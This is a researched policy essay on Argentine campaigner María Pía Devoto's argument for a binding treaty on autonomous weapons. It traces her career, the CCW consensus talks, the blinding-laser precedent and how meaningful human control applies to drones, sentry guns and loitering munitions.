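# María Pía Devoto's case for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons

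## Who is María Pía Devoto, and which weapons does she want governed?

María Pía Devoto is an Argentine disarmament campaigner who wants governments to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. She directs the Asociación para Políticas Públicas (APP), a non-governmental organisation in Argentina, and for years she coordinated SEHLAC (Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe), a network of disarmament organisations across the region. She also belongs to Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for such a treaty.

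Devoto argues that no machine should decide whether to kill someone. She accepts some autonomy in weapons, but says people must keep meaningful control over choosing and attacking targets, because a machine has no compassion and cannot weigh a complex, changing situation. She concludes that governments, led by those of Latin America, should negotiate an international prohibition.

All of this comes from remarks Devoto made to the Argentine news agency Télam in February 2020, reported in Notife's *Buenos Aires* (2020). She repeated the point about human control in an October 2023 interview at UN headquarters in New York for La Marea's *La batalla contra los robots asesinos (1)*, calling it the key to the campaign's demands.

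Her public record is small, mostly in Spanish, and consists of press interviews, briefings to officials and documents of the networks she works in. Journalists tend to print a few sentences of hers among campaign material, so it can be hard to tell which claims are hers. The Télam report, for example, gives a definition of a killer robot and a list of dangers without naming a speaker. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists SEHLAC among the speakers at UN consultations on 13 May 2025, but identifies its delegate only as "Ms." SEHLAC's statement is therefore evidence of what the network wanted, but cannot be attributed to Devoto.

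### From small arms to killer robots

Devoto worked on guns before she turned to autonomous weapons. A short entry in *Fuerzas de Cambio IV* (2020), a volume on women in disarmament from UNLIREC, the UN's regional disarmament centre for Latin America and the Caribbean, gives the most useful outline of her career. It dates her work on international security, disarmament, arms control and gender from 2002, and lists her as director of both APP and SEHLAC. In its only quotation from her, she says that women lead the activism in a field that men otherwise dominate. The volume places her in the chapter on alliances and leaves autonomous weapons to two other campaigners, Wanda Muñoz of Mexico and Hazel Villalobos of Costa Rica, so it adds nothing to Devoto's own argument.

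In January 2006 Devoto spoke at the UN for the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA), a worldwide network of groups working against gun violence. She addressed a committee preparing the first review of the UN's 2001 programme against the illicit trade in small arms. According to the UN summary of the session, IANSA's members discussed the human impact of these weapons, the rules that govern them, and their accumulation and misuse.

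In Argentina, she worked through the Red Argentina para el Desarme, a group of civil society organisations concerned with armed violence. La Marea describes her as its founder. According to UNLIREC, the group took an active part in designing and running the voluntary gun surrender programme that the government launched at the end of 2006.

SEHLAC dates from 2008, according to UIA's *Seguridad Humana en América Latina y el Caribe (SEHLAC)*, an entry in a yearbook of international organisations. Its stated aim is to reduce armed violence in Latin America and the Caribbean through public awareness, lobbying and work on public policy. The network joined the coalition against killer robots and was on its steering committee by February 2020. That month, APP hosted the coalition's global meeting in Buenos Aires. Stop Killer Robots' *Global meeting in Buenos Aires* names Devoto as both SEHLAC's coordinator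 and the leader of the local team.

UNLIREC's entry also connects her with international campaigns on landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade, nuclear weapons and explosive weapons. Four of those causes had produced treaties, on landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008, the arms trade in 2013 and nuclear weapons in 2017, so a treaty is a normal campaign goal for someone with her background.

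It is harder to establish when Devoto took up the issue of autonomous weapons. The coalition began in 2013 with the aim of banning fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively, according to Carnegie Council's *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales*. In Stop Killer Robots' *Maria Pia*, an undated first-person profile, Devoto recalls hearing about killer robots early on but gives no year. She admits that she did not understand the issue or its implications until she became more involved in the campaign.

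Her position at SEHLAC has probably changed since. *We urge Paraguay and UN member states to regulate autonomous weapons*, published in May 2024 by TEDIC, a Paraguayan organisation that works on technology and human rights, still gives her title as coordinator. On 10 April 2024 she had joined by video a working group that TEDIC set up with Paraguayan state institutions. Invitations had gone to the defence and foreign ministries, the National Defence Council and the science committees of both houses of congress. In 2023 La Marea called her head of public policy at SEHLAC, apparently by mixing up the names of her two organisations. A later UNLIREC directory of women in the field, undated but mentioning a book from 2025, lists Maria Eugenia Villarreal as SEHLAC's regional coordinator and does not list Devoto. Villarreal most likely took over some time after May 2024, so it is safer to say that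 Devoto *has coordinated* SEHLAC than that she coordinates it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Bonnie Docherty, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs" (Docherty, 2023, *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*). The Red Cross similarly defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023).

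Typically, a person activates such a weapon for a given area and period. Its sensors collect data, such as heat, shape or a radar signal, and its software compares them with a stored description of a target. If they match, the weapon fires. The person may know what kind of thing it will attack, but not which one, when or in what surroundings.

A weapon's *critical functions* are selecting a target and attacking it. Other functions can be automated without making the weapon autonomous in this sense. An aircraft that takes off and follows a route unaided, for example, is only navigating. Devoto makes the same distinction. She told Télam that the campaign does not oppose a degree of autonomy in weapons, provided that the critical functions remain under meaningful human control.

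The Télam report describes killer robots more narrowly than Docherty does, as systems able to select and attack targets *without meaningful human control*. A missile-defence gun that fires by itself at incoming rockets is an autonomous weapon on Docherty's wording, however closely its crew supervises it, but might not be on Télam's if the supervision is good enough. A ban on autonomous weapons would cover very different arsenals depending on which definition a treaty used. Docherty first defines the whole class, then criticises the systems within it that target people and those that apply force without meaningful human control.

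Remotely piloted drones fall outside both definitions. The Télam report gives the example of the American drone that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. The campaign did not count it even as a precursor of killer robots, because a human operator controlled it, though from thousands of kilometres away. (The article does not name the source of this explanation, but Devoto is the last person quoted before it.) The campaign did count a stationary South Korean robot that could identify, track and shoot intruders as a precursor. The distinction does not depend on distance from the target. Nor does it depend on whether there is a crew on board, since the software could also run in a tank, a fighter aircraft or a warship, according to the report.

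Software that only recommends targets is a harder case. A decision-support system sifts surveillance data and proposes people or buildings to strike, an officer approves or rejects each proposal, and someone else carries out the attack. Because a human makes the selection, the system isn't an autonomous weapon under the definitions above. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network's *Statement to informal exchanges on AI MD* (2026), delivered in Geneva in June, linked such systems to massive civilian casualties in Gaza. The network argued that time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, undermine human oversight even where it nominally exists. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds still counts as making the selection, even though this defeats the purpose of having a human make it. This is the youth network's argument, not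 Devoto's, but it bears on her demand because a treaty confined to weapons that select their own targets would not cover this software.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

The main intergovernmental talks on these weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. The convention itself contains general provisions, such as where the rules apply and how to amend them. Separate protocols restrict particular types of weapons, such as mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and blinding lasers (added in 1995). A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and can leave the rest. States can therefore regulate a new weapon by adding a protocol, which binds only the states that consent to it.

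States have discussed autonomous weapons in this setting since 2014, and since 2017 mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE is more a meeting of government delegations than a panel of specialists. Any state party can take part, and campaigners and the Red Cross attend and speak. The group discusses the issues and drafts possible elements of an instrument, but it cannot adopt a treaty. It reports to the states parties, who decide what to do with its work.

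Since 2024 the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revises as delegations comment on it. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on that text. Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) points out that this was about a third of the convention's 128 parties at the time. The group met again from 31 August to 4 September 2026, ahead of the convention's review conference that November. The coalition's interventions at that session, listed in Stop Killer Robots' *Research and resources*, covered human control and "characterisation", among other topics. Diplomats use "characterisation" to mean defining an autonomous weapon, and states were still negotiating that definition twelve years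 into the talks.

Both the group and the convention decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no state party objects. La Marea calls this unanimity, but consensus does not require anyone to vote in favour, and a government that dislikes a proposal can let it through by staying silent. A single government that objects can block a protocol, a mandate to negotiate one or a paragraph in a report. Delegations that want an agreed text therefore have a reason to weaken it in advance to suit the most reluctant state.

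Devoto had seen this long before the campaign on autonomous weapons existed. The small-arms committee she addressed in January 2006 also worked by consensus. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organisation, reported that year that a handful of governments could block even the mildest proposals there, and that two weeks of meetings ended without a draft text or an agenda for the next meeting.

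The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a resolution by majority vote. La Marea reports that in December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions. The four states that voted against, Russia, India, Belarus and Mali, are all parties to the CCW, where any one of them could have blocked the text. However, an Assembly resolution of this kind creates no treaty obligations.

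### How far the technology has come

When the coalition formed in 2013, it was campaigning largely against weapons that did not yet exist. In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and others signed an open letter that predicted their deployment within years, not decades. In February 2020 Télam still reported that lethal fully autonomous weapons did not exist. In the same article the computer scientist Vanina Martínez, of Argentina's national research council, said that the money and computing tools to build them were already available. At that time the campaign could point only to precursors such as the South Korean robot.

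By 2023 the description had changed. That year UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, mentioned reports that forces had deployed systems with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine and Libya. La Marea reported that developers had produced drones, drone swarms, ships and submarines able to act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and that some had already been used. In March 2025, campaigners stated flatly in TEDIC's *The automation of warfare through Killer Robots* that lethal autonomous weapons exist.

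In 2026 the large military powers are competing over the machines that underlie autonomous weapons. Common Dreams, an American news site, describes an escalating arms race and cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials thought the American programme for unmanned combat drones was behind China's. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, the Austrian ambassador Alexander Kmentt (2026) told Asian and Pacific officials in April that this was a decisive year for the subject, partly because of the diplomatic decisions due before it ended.

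However, an unmanned combat drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, and the arms-race reporting does not establish how many of these machines select their own targets, partly because outsiders can rarely check. The same drone model may wait for an operator's approval or act without it, depending on its software settings. La Marea found that manufacturers cite confidentiality clauses when asked how much their products can decide without supervision, or who is buying them.

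## What has she asked governments for, and how has that changed?

In her recorded statements, Devoto asks governments to ban weapons that attack without meaningful human control. She has never asked them to ban all autonomy in weapons. Meanwhile, the coalition worked out what a treaty should contain, and campaigners and diplomats began to talk less about a "ban" and more about "prohibitions and regulations".

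Her earliest known dated statement on autonomous weapons is from 2020. The closest thing to an earlier one is a photo caption in Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), which says, in the coalition's words, that she and another campaigner, Hayley Ramsey-Jones, "want a ban on killer robots". SEHLAC's position from 2017 to 2019 cannot be taken as hers, because someone else spoke for the network. The Colombian campaign against landmines represented it on the coalition's steering committee in October 2018 (Stop Killer Robots, 2018).

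Human Rights Watch (2016), one of the coalition's founders, had published a long defence of a preventive ban. In March 2019, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch delivered Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Options for Future Work* (2019) to CCW states. She told them the coalition would prefer a binding treaty that prohibited weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and established such control as a principle. Both ideas were therefore coalition policy before Devoto's first interview on record.

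### The appeal in Buenos Aires

From 26 to 28 February 2020, Devoto's organisation hosted the coalition's second global meeting, which brought more than 80 campaigners from 35 countries to Buenos Aires. Devoto spoke at the opening press conference alongside Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. According to Stop Killer Robots, the speakers asked Argentina's newly elected government and other Latin American governments to help launch negotiations on a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. During the week, a small delegation met the defence minister, Agustín Rossi, the deputy foreign minister, Pablo Tettamanti, and two senators. The coalition does not name the delegation's members or report how the officials replied.

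Devoto's remarks to Télam, which Notife reprinted, are the fullest statement of the demand in her own words. She called on the region's governments to lead negotiations and said the campaign was promoting a preventive ban "similar to" the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. She also accepted some autonomy in that interview, so she was using "ban" in a limited sense.

The campaigners also met diplomats from Argentina and Paraguay to discuss the limits of the CCW talks and how to negotiate a ban treaty elsewhere. So the coalition was already considering leaving the forum that had produced Devoto's precedent.

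### The blinding-laser precedent

The ban she cited is Protocol IV to the CCW, which states adopted at the convention's first review conference. Article 1 forbids states to use laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, or to transfer such weapons to anyone. Article 2 lets armies keep using other military lasers if they take all feasible precautions against causing permanent blindness. Article 3 exempts blindness that results incidentally from the legitimate use of a laser.

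This precedent is useful to Devoto because states acted before blinding lasers were in general use, based on the harm they expected the weapons to do. The protocol also bans only a narrow class of laser weapons and sets a condition on other laser systems, so someone who offers it as a model for autonomous weapons is not asking for a ban on every weapon that contains autonomous software.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the reason for the ban. Devoto told Télam that people had understood that blinding lasers would cause excessive harm, so the objection was to the injury itself. An autonomous weapon may fire an ordinary shell, which wounds its victim just as it would if a soldier had chosen the target, so the objection in that case is to how the weapon selected the person. A laser built to blind is also easier to identify than a drone built to attack by itself, since a software setting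 may be all that separates that drone from one that waits for an operator.

Armies also have more to lose this time than they did with blinding lasers, which offered them much less. In her 2023 interview with La Marea, Devoto said that the countries that resist most have invested heavily in these systems because they see an advantage in fully autonomous weapons. She said they describe such a weapon as a soldier who does not sleep or get hungry and who can withstand radiation and extreme temperatures.

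The word "preventive" also suited the campaign better when the weapons it opposed did not yet exist. Forces have since reportedly used systems with autonomous capabilities, so a treaty could now be preventive only for types that are not yet in general use.

Pamela Velásquez of Chile, also a member of SEHLAC, makes the same comparison in *Activismo en la cuestión de los SAALs*, a collection of activists' testimonies. She cites blinding lasers as proof that prohibition can prevent unnecessary suffering. In November 2026 the CCW states agreed to more talks on autonomous weapons but made no firm commitment to restrain them, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

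### SEHLAC's letter of June 2020

Four months after the Buenos Aires meeting, SEHLAC (2020) drafted a template letter for its members to send to governments. It has blanks for the names and titles of the sender and recipient, and this version is addressed to the state of El Salvador. The heading gives Buenos Aires as the place of writing. Devoto coordinated the network and worked in Argentina, so she may well have contributed to it, but the letter is unsigned and is evidence only of SEHLAC's position.

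SEHLAC asks the Salvadoran state to support the call to ban fully autonomous weapons and to work for measurable progress by the CCW's review conference in December 2021. It also suggests that governments send the CCW written comments identifying the factors that determine how much human control a weapon needs and describing the legal framework they want, whether a binding prohibition "or another form of regulation".

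The last phrase is more likely a translation from a coalition paper than a retreat from the ban. SEHLAC attached to the letter Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020), which ends with the same two recommendations in almost the same words. The coalition was asking governments to state their preference, but earlier in the paper it had called a treaty the best framework and said that political declarations and codes of conduct were insufficient by themselves.

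*Los riesgos de las armas autónomas*, a booklet by Muñoz and Díaz that SEHLAC produced the same year, explicitly calls on the states of Latin America and the Caribbean to ban fully autonomous weapons through a new treaty and national laws. Devoto is not among its authors or named contributors. The booklet defines autonomous weapons as those that could select and attack targets without meaningful human control, so demanding a ban on them amounts to demanding that such control be preserved.

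### What the treaty would ban and what it would regulate

Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) had already set out a design that combined a ban with rules for other weapons when Devoto spoke to Télam. Docherty and her law students at Harvard had prepared the paper for the coalition, and campaigners handed out a Spanish translation at the Buenos Aires meeting.

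The treaty would apply to every weapon that uses sensor inputs to select and engage targets. States would have a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as in war, and more specific rules would put this obligation into effect.

Some of these rules prohibit developing, producing and using weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, such as a system too complex for its users to understand or one that changes critical settings without a person's authorisation. Unpredictability has since become a common ground for a ban. At a UN meeting in May 2025, most of the states that called for a treaty wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Under the 2019 design, the treaty *could* also prohibit systems that target people, even if they are under meaningful human control. These systems represent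 a person by data such as weight, heat or sound, which the coalition considers an offence against human dignity.

States would have to ensure meaningful human control over the use of all other systems that select and engage targets. The treaty could set minimum standards of reliability and predictability, limit how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and require operators to understand the weapon before they activate it.

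Suppose an army releases a small drone over a town to find and attack anything with the body heat and outline of an adult on foot. A treaty that included the ban on targeting people would prohibit this weapon outright, even if the army confined the drone to one street for ten minutes or had an officer watching a live feed, ready to abort. Those measures might improve control, but the weapon would still select people by sensor profile.

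A ship's missile defence uses similar steps. Its radar detects a fast object on a collision course, its software compares the object's speed and path with those of an anti-ship missile, and a gun fires automatically because the crew may have only seconds to react. Because the target is a missile, the navy could keep the system if it met certain conditions. The crew might have to know what else the radar could mistake for a missile, use the automatic mode only for short periods, restrict it to a zone around the ship and be able to switch it off. If a software update let the system rewrite its own target profile without anyone's approval, the weapon could fall under the ban.

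Weapons that attack vehicles are harder to classify. A tank is an object, but destroying it usually kills the people inside, so negotiators would have to decide whether a system that targets tanks also targets people.

The coalition's position on targeting people later hardened. By 2023, Docherty and Wareham were writing in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* that the coalition, the Red Cross and many states believed a treaty *should* ban systems that target people. This is a clearer change in substance than the move from "ban" to "prohibitions and regulations".

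### The Belén Communiqué and the Paraguay briefing

Costa Rica's government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, held the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023. Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Belén Communiqué there, in which they called for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding international treaty "with prohibitions and regulations" on autonomy in weapons. The Tico Times reported that representatives of 33 countries made the call, while Docherty and Wareham write that "over 30" states adopted the text.

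The coalition noted in its 2020 commentary that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc made up mainly of developing countries, had already called repeatedly for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The communiqué added the support of nearly a whole region. Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, pointed out in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* that the communiqué was a political commitment and set no roadmap. It also left the choice of forum open, mentioning both the CCW and "other multilateral fora". Article 36 welcomed the inclusion of Caribbean states that had no seat in the CCW.

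Devoto had asked for this kind of leadership three years earlier. There is no record of whether she attended the conference or influenced its wording, so she can't be credited with the result.

In September 2022 Devoto took part in a panel in Paraguay after a screening of *Immoral Code*, a documentary about killer robots, according to TEDIC's *Killer Robots*. She discussed the subject again with Paraguayan officials in the online briefing of 10 April 2024. The UN had asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons that February, and TEDIC had convened the working group to help prepare a response.

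According to TEDIC, Devoto explained the ethical and social challenges of autonomous weapons and emphasised Paraguay's role in the global debate on their "use and regulation". TEDIC's summary includes no quotation from her and no specific request, so it cannot show that she had replaced a ban with regulation. The clearest demand that spring came from Paraguayan civil society organisations, which urged the state to negotiate a binding instrument that rejects automated killing and guarantees meaningful human control. TEDIC ended its account by calling for autonomous weapons to be both banned and regulated, which suggests that campaigners did not see the two as alternatives.

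### Argentina's position

In 2020 Télam counted Argentina among 30 countries that had called for a ban at the CCW, but Argentina's own proposals at the time were more cautious. In working papers from 2018 and 2019, Argentina stressed states' existing duty to check whether new weapons are lawful, according to the foreign ministry's *Informe Voluntario Nacional* (2024), a report on humanitarian law. The ministry says new measures could strengthen this duty and give states common criteria for the checks.

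Argentina went further in 2022, when it and other members of the "Group of 13" presented a draft for a sixth CCW protocol. The ministry says these countries want a binding instrument to regulate or prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, depending on the case, an approach close to the coalition's.

The disagreement is more about the forum. The ministry claims the Costa Rica conference revealed a shared view that states *must* negotiate the instrument within the CCW, although the communiqué had left other routes open. Argentina chaired CCW talks on a cluster munitions protocol, which failed, and then took part in the separate process that led to the 2008 treaty. It did not sign that treaty, saying the text was not ambitious enough. Argentina could likewise support a treaty on autonomous weapons in principle and stay out of one that other states negotiate outside the CCW.

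Members of Argentina's Congress have put forward two texts on the subject, both draft declarations of opinion, not bills. In *Proyecto de Declaración*, Stolbizer, El Sukaria and colleagues (2022) proposed that the Chamber of Deputies express deep concern about the militarisation of artificial intelligence. They support a binding instrument only in their explanatory notes, where they also cite the SEHLAC network's booklet for figures on errors in facial recognition.

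Two years later, Stolbizer (2024), in *Proyecto de Declaración*, asked the chamber to endorse remarks that Argentina's ambassador, Carlos Foradori, had made to the GGE. In the passage Stolbizer quotes, Foradori calls for a robust "regulatory framework" that strikes a balance and protects innocent people, and does not mention a ban.

Stolbizer also records that Argentina voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The Assembly adopted another resolution in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported the 2026 text. These totals do not show how Argentina voted, and its 2023 vote is a poor guide because Argentina has been willing to vote differently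 from most states on disarmament. In the Assembly's 2025 session, it was the only state to abstain on a resolution about transparency in outer space that 173 states supported, according to the United Nations.

### Did Devoto change her mind?

Her own words suggest that her aim stayed the same. In a 2020 interview, she asked for a ban but accepted some autonomy. When she told La Marea in 2023 that human control was the key demand, she was repeating a condition she had already set. Her emphasis may have shifted with the coalition's, since she shares its vocabulary and tends to speak for the campaign, as when she told Télam what "we" were promoting. But two interviews are too few to show that she followed each change in the campaign's policy.

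Devoto's recorded position on weapons that target people may be less strict than the coalition's. Taken literally, her 2020 formula would allow a drone that targets people by their body heat if someone kept meaningful control over its critical functions. The coalition would ban that drone even with that control. Devoto may well agree with the coalition, but she has not addressed the point in any known statement.

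There is also no known statement by her from 2025 or 2026. Her last dated quotation is from October 2023, and her last dated appearance is the Paraguay briefing. Her view of the November 2026 agreement is therefore unknown. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

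## Why does she make human control the test?

Devoto objects to autonomous weapons for two reasons, and human control addresses both. She thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, and she doubts that a machine can judge a battlefield well enough to make that decision. If a person keeps control of the attack, that person makes the decision and can supply the judgement. She has never set out this argument in one place, so this account pieces it together from a handful of short remarks, mostly to journalists.

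### What she has said

Her earliest argument on record is moral. In February 2020 she told Télam, according to Notife, that delegating the decision to kill to a machine is "completely unacceptable". She attached no condition about how well the machine works. In the same interview, she countered the claim that robot soldiers feel no hunger, tiredness or pain by saying that machines lack compassion and cannot analyse a changing situation.

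In 2023 she made her most specific complaint, that the user of such a weapon does not choose when or where it uses force and cannot deactivate it. The Argentine newspaper Hoy Día took this sentence from another paper, which it does not name, so the quotation is second-hand and lacks its context. The complaint does not apply to every autonomous weapon, because an army can confine one to a single area for one hour and keep a way to switch it off. She may have meant that the user does not choose the exact time and place of each attack, which depend on what the sensors detect. That is true of autonomous weapons in general, but only some of them cannot be deactivated.

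In her 2023 interview with La Marea, she called human control the key demand but did not define it. In her Stop Killer Robots profile, she says that growing autonomy in weapons turns warfare into "a total dehumanization". She mentions this among her worries about automation in general, alongside lost privacy and lost jobs.

### Would an accurate machine satisfy her?

Devoto's moral claim would rule out even a weapon that only ever attacked people whom the laws of war allow it to attack, because the machine would still be deciding who dies. Other campaigners make the claim in almost the same terms, including her SEHLAC colleague Wanda Muñoz in Nobel Women's Initiative's *It is unacceptable for a machine to decide, basically on its own* and the philosopher Peter Asaro in La Marea's *Una máquina no debería poder decidir si una persona vive o muere* (2024). By August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross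 were also warning of "a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

It is hard to say what counts as delegating the decision to kill. A commander who sends a weapon to attack anyone carrying a rifle in a certain street has arguably already decided to kill those people, and the software only finds them. Devoto can use human control to judge how far the decision has been delegated. The more the user knows about whom the weapon will hit, where and when, the more the decision is the user's own.

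Devoto's point about compassion is partly moral and partly practical. A soldier may choose not to shoot an enemy who is running away, even when the law allows it. Engineers could program a weapon to hold fire in such cases, which would spare the enemy, but nobody would have shown mercy. Devoto doesn't say whether she values compassion for its own sake or for its effect on the person spared, and better software could answer her objection only if she values it for its effect.

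Her claim that machines cannot analyse a changing situation is entirely practical, and it is now the most dated part of her case, because AI systems interpret images and complex situations far better than they did in February 2020. The claim is still plausible for a small drone, which has to run its software on a light onboard computer while an enemy tries to deceive its camera.

The Télam article lists dangers including a lower threshold for going to war, a gap in responsibility, unpredictability and a new arms race, but it doesn't attribute them to anyone, so they cannot count as Devoto's own argument. The article's warning about error comes from Vanina Martínez, who said that hackers could get into the software and that programming mistakes, once passed on to a weapon, would cause a disaster. Devoto and the other speakers at that week's press briefing also warned that autonomous weapons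 could worsen inequality and be used for gender-based violence, but Stop Killer Robots attributes this concern to the speakers jointly.

Better technology would weaken some of these arguments more than others. More reliable software would make fewer mistakes, and good records would help investigators trace the rest. But better weapons could lower the threshold for war further, because a government could attack while risking fewer of its own soldiers. Remotely piloted drones already have this effect, and Devoto's test allows them, so the threshold argument cannot explain why she requires human control.

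### What control consists of

Campaigners and diplomats have broken meaningful human control into parts. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of the weapon a key component. In practice, this means knowing what the weapon will do in given conditions, though not necessarily how its code works. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that control is meaningful only if the weapon selects and attacks targets predictably and reliably.

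Users also need to know the context, meaning who and what is in the area when the weapon attacks. Limits on the weapon help keep that knowledge accurate. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, Bonnie Docherty listed the limits in the draft then before the GGE. They covered target type, time, space, scale and number of engagements. The draft also required that only a human could change the target or mission, and that someone could deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

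Devoto's 2023 remark covers time, place and the power to intervene, and her 2020 remark covers context. She has not mentioned understanding the system in any known statement, although the other parts of human control depend on it. An operator who does not know how a weapon can fail may not realise when to switch it off.

### Three weapons

The American drone that killed Qasem Soleimani passes the test because the people who ordered the strike chose him as the target and an operator controlled the weapon. The operator was far away, so control depended on video and other intelligence good enough to show what was happening at the target. Passing the test does not make the killing lawful, since people with full control of a weapon can still choose the wrong target.

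South Korea's fixed sentry robot is harder to judge. It does well on area, because it stays in one place and its users can learn the ground in front of it. They can also predict who is likely to appear there, at least along a closed border. But its targets are people, and its sensor may not distinguish a soldier from a lost farmer or someone trying to surrender. A person still makes the decision if a guard must look at the image and approve each shot. If the gun fires by itself, nobody decides about that particular intruder, and a guard who can only abort may have a second or two to do it. Télam's description of the robot as able to "identify, track and shoot" fits both versions.

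Tica Font, in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, classifies sentry guns of this kind as automatic rather than autonomous, because their algorithms follow precise criteria set by a human operator. Devoto's test does not depend on this distinction, because a simple rule to shoot anyone who crosses a line removes the human decision just as effectively as a complicated program would.

The GGE's latest wording also applies regardless of how the software works. In September 2026 the group described a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention, with loss of life as the result, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair stressed that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever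 its designers intended. A sentry gun with an automatic mode would therefore probably count even if guards normally approved every shot. Whether the guards had enough control over it would be a separate question.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives into it. Some wait for an operator to choose the target, but suppose soldiers launch one set to attack any military vehicle within five kilometres during the next hour. They have limited the area, the time and the type of target, and they may know how well the software recognises vehicles. But their knowledge of the context becomes more out of date with every minute of flight. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A munition that still treated the bus as a target would attack its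 civilian passengers.

An operator with a live video feed could stop that attack. But armies want such weapons partly because they keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and the operator can't intervene once the link is lost. Señorans (2024), in a paper for an Argentine military college, warns of the same danger to civilians when the situation suddenly changes and no human can confirm or abort the mission. A shorter flight or a smaller area would reduce the risk. This munition fails Devoto's test if the link is likely to break and civilians are likely to enter the area, but the same model might meet the test if used over an empty stretch of sea.

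The chair's explanation also shows where target selection begins. If soldiers pick out a particular formation and send the munition against it, they have determined the targets themselves. If they give it a category, such as tanks, and it determines which ones to attack, the system counts as autonomous. A Ukrainian drone described in *Ucrania ve nacer la era de los robots asesinos impulsados por IA* (Mozur and Satariano, 2024) is close to this boundary. In a demonstration outside Kyiv, its software used the camera to follow a motorcycle. If a person had chosen the motorcycle first, the software was only tracking it.

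### Objections and replies

The states most resistant to a treaty make a military case for autonomy that Devoto summed up as the soldier who does not sleep. She replied in 2020 that such a soldier also lacks compassion and judgement, accepting that the military advantages are real.

A better reply, though not one she has made, is that most of these advantages come from taking the crew out of the weapon. A remotely piloted drone doesn't sleep either, and its operators can work in shifts. Autonomy adds faster reactions, attacks that continue without a radio link, and fewer operators for many weapons. In these cases, requiring human control is a real military disadvantage. The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons argued that any advantage would not last. It predicted that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or scarce raw materials, and that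 they would reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. That is a good reason for armies to give them up together, but a weak reason for one army to give them up while its rivals keep them.

Supporters of military AI also expect it to be more precise. The Hoy Día article that quotes Devoto cites an unnamed report that machines could reduce collateral damage but could also get out of control, and an unnamed expert who says greater precision depends on good data. If an autonomous weapon did kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, governments that accepted Devoto's moral claim would have to accept more civilian deaths to keep the decision in human hands. This is the most serious objection to her position, and she has not addressed it in any known statement.

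The ICRC replies that precision is unlikely to help enough when autonomous weapons are aimed at people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. A weapon can hit its target precisely and still have selected the wrong person. Armies can also put accurate guidance in weapons whose targets a human has selected, so saving civilians and keeping human control conflict less often. They still conflict where a machine would select targets more accurately than a human.

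Russia and the United States are among the governments that think existing humanitarian law is enough, according to a 2026 Reuters report in ThePrint. This law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions in attack. Turkey told the GGE in September 2026 that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not mean constant, direct control of a weapon.

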